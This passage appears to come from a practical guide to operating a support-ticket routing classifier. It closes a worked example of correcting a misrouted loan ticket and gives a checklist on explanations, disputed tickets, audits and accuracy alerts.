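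| Maintainers, at the next retraining | Run the ticket again. The pair "loan payment" adds 0.4 to the score for Loans, which now wins by 1.4 to 1.2. They save the new version. |
| Ayla | Tells the engineer and both team managers what has changed. |
| Mobile's manager | Checks a month later whether fewer loan tickets arrive. |

The customer's problem is solved at the third step, without waiting for the classifier. The obvious fix, removing the word the engineer complained about, would have made routing worse. The engineer's comment was still useful because it led Ayla to the other 44 misassigned tickets.

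### A checklist

A company can test whether the job is done by trying these things on real tickets:

- A new member of a receiving team can tell from the screen why a ticket arrived and where to send it next.
- When two teams refuse the same ticket, everyone knows who decides.
- The maintainers can pick a ticket from six months ago and produce the reasons that applied then.
- At least one complaint has changed the data or the inputs, and the person who made it has heard about the change.
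- The company knows how many rejected tickets came back to the team that rejected them.
- Someone receives a warning when accuracy falls, whether across the company or in a single team.
- People who pass on explanations can say which part came from the classifier and which part is their own.
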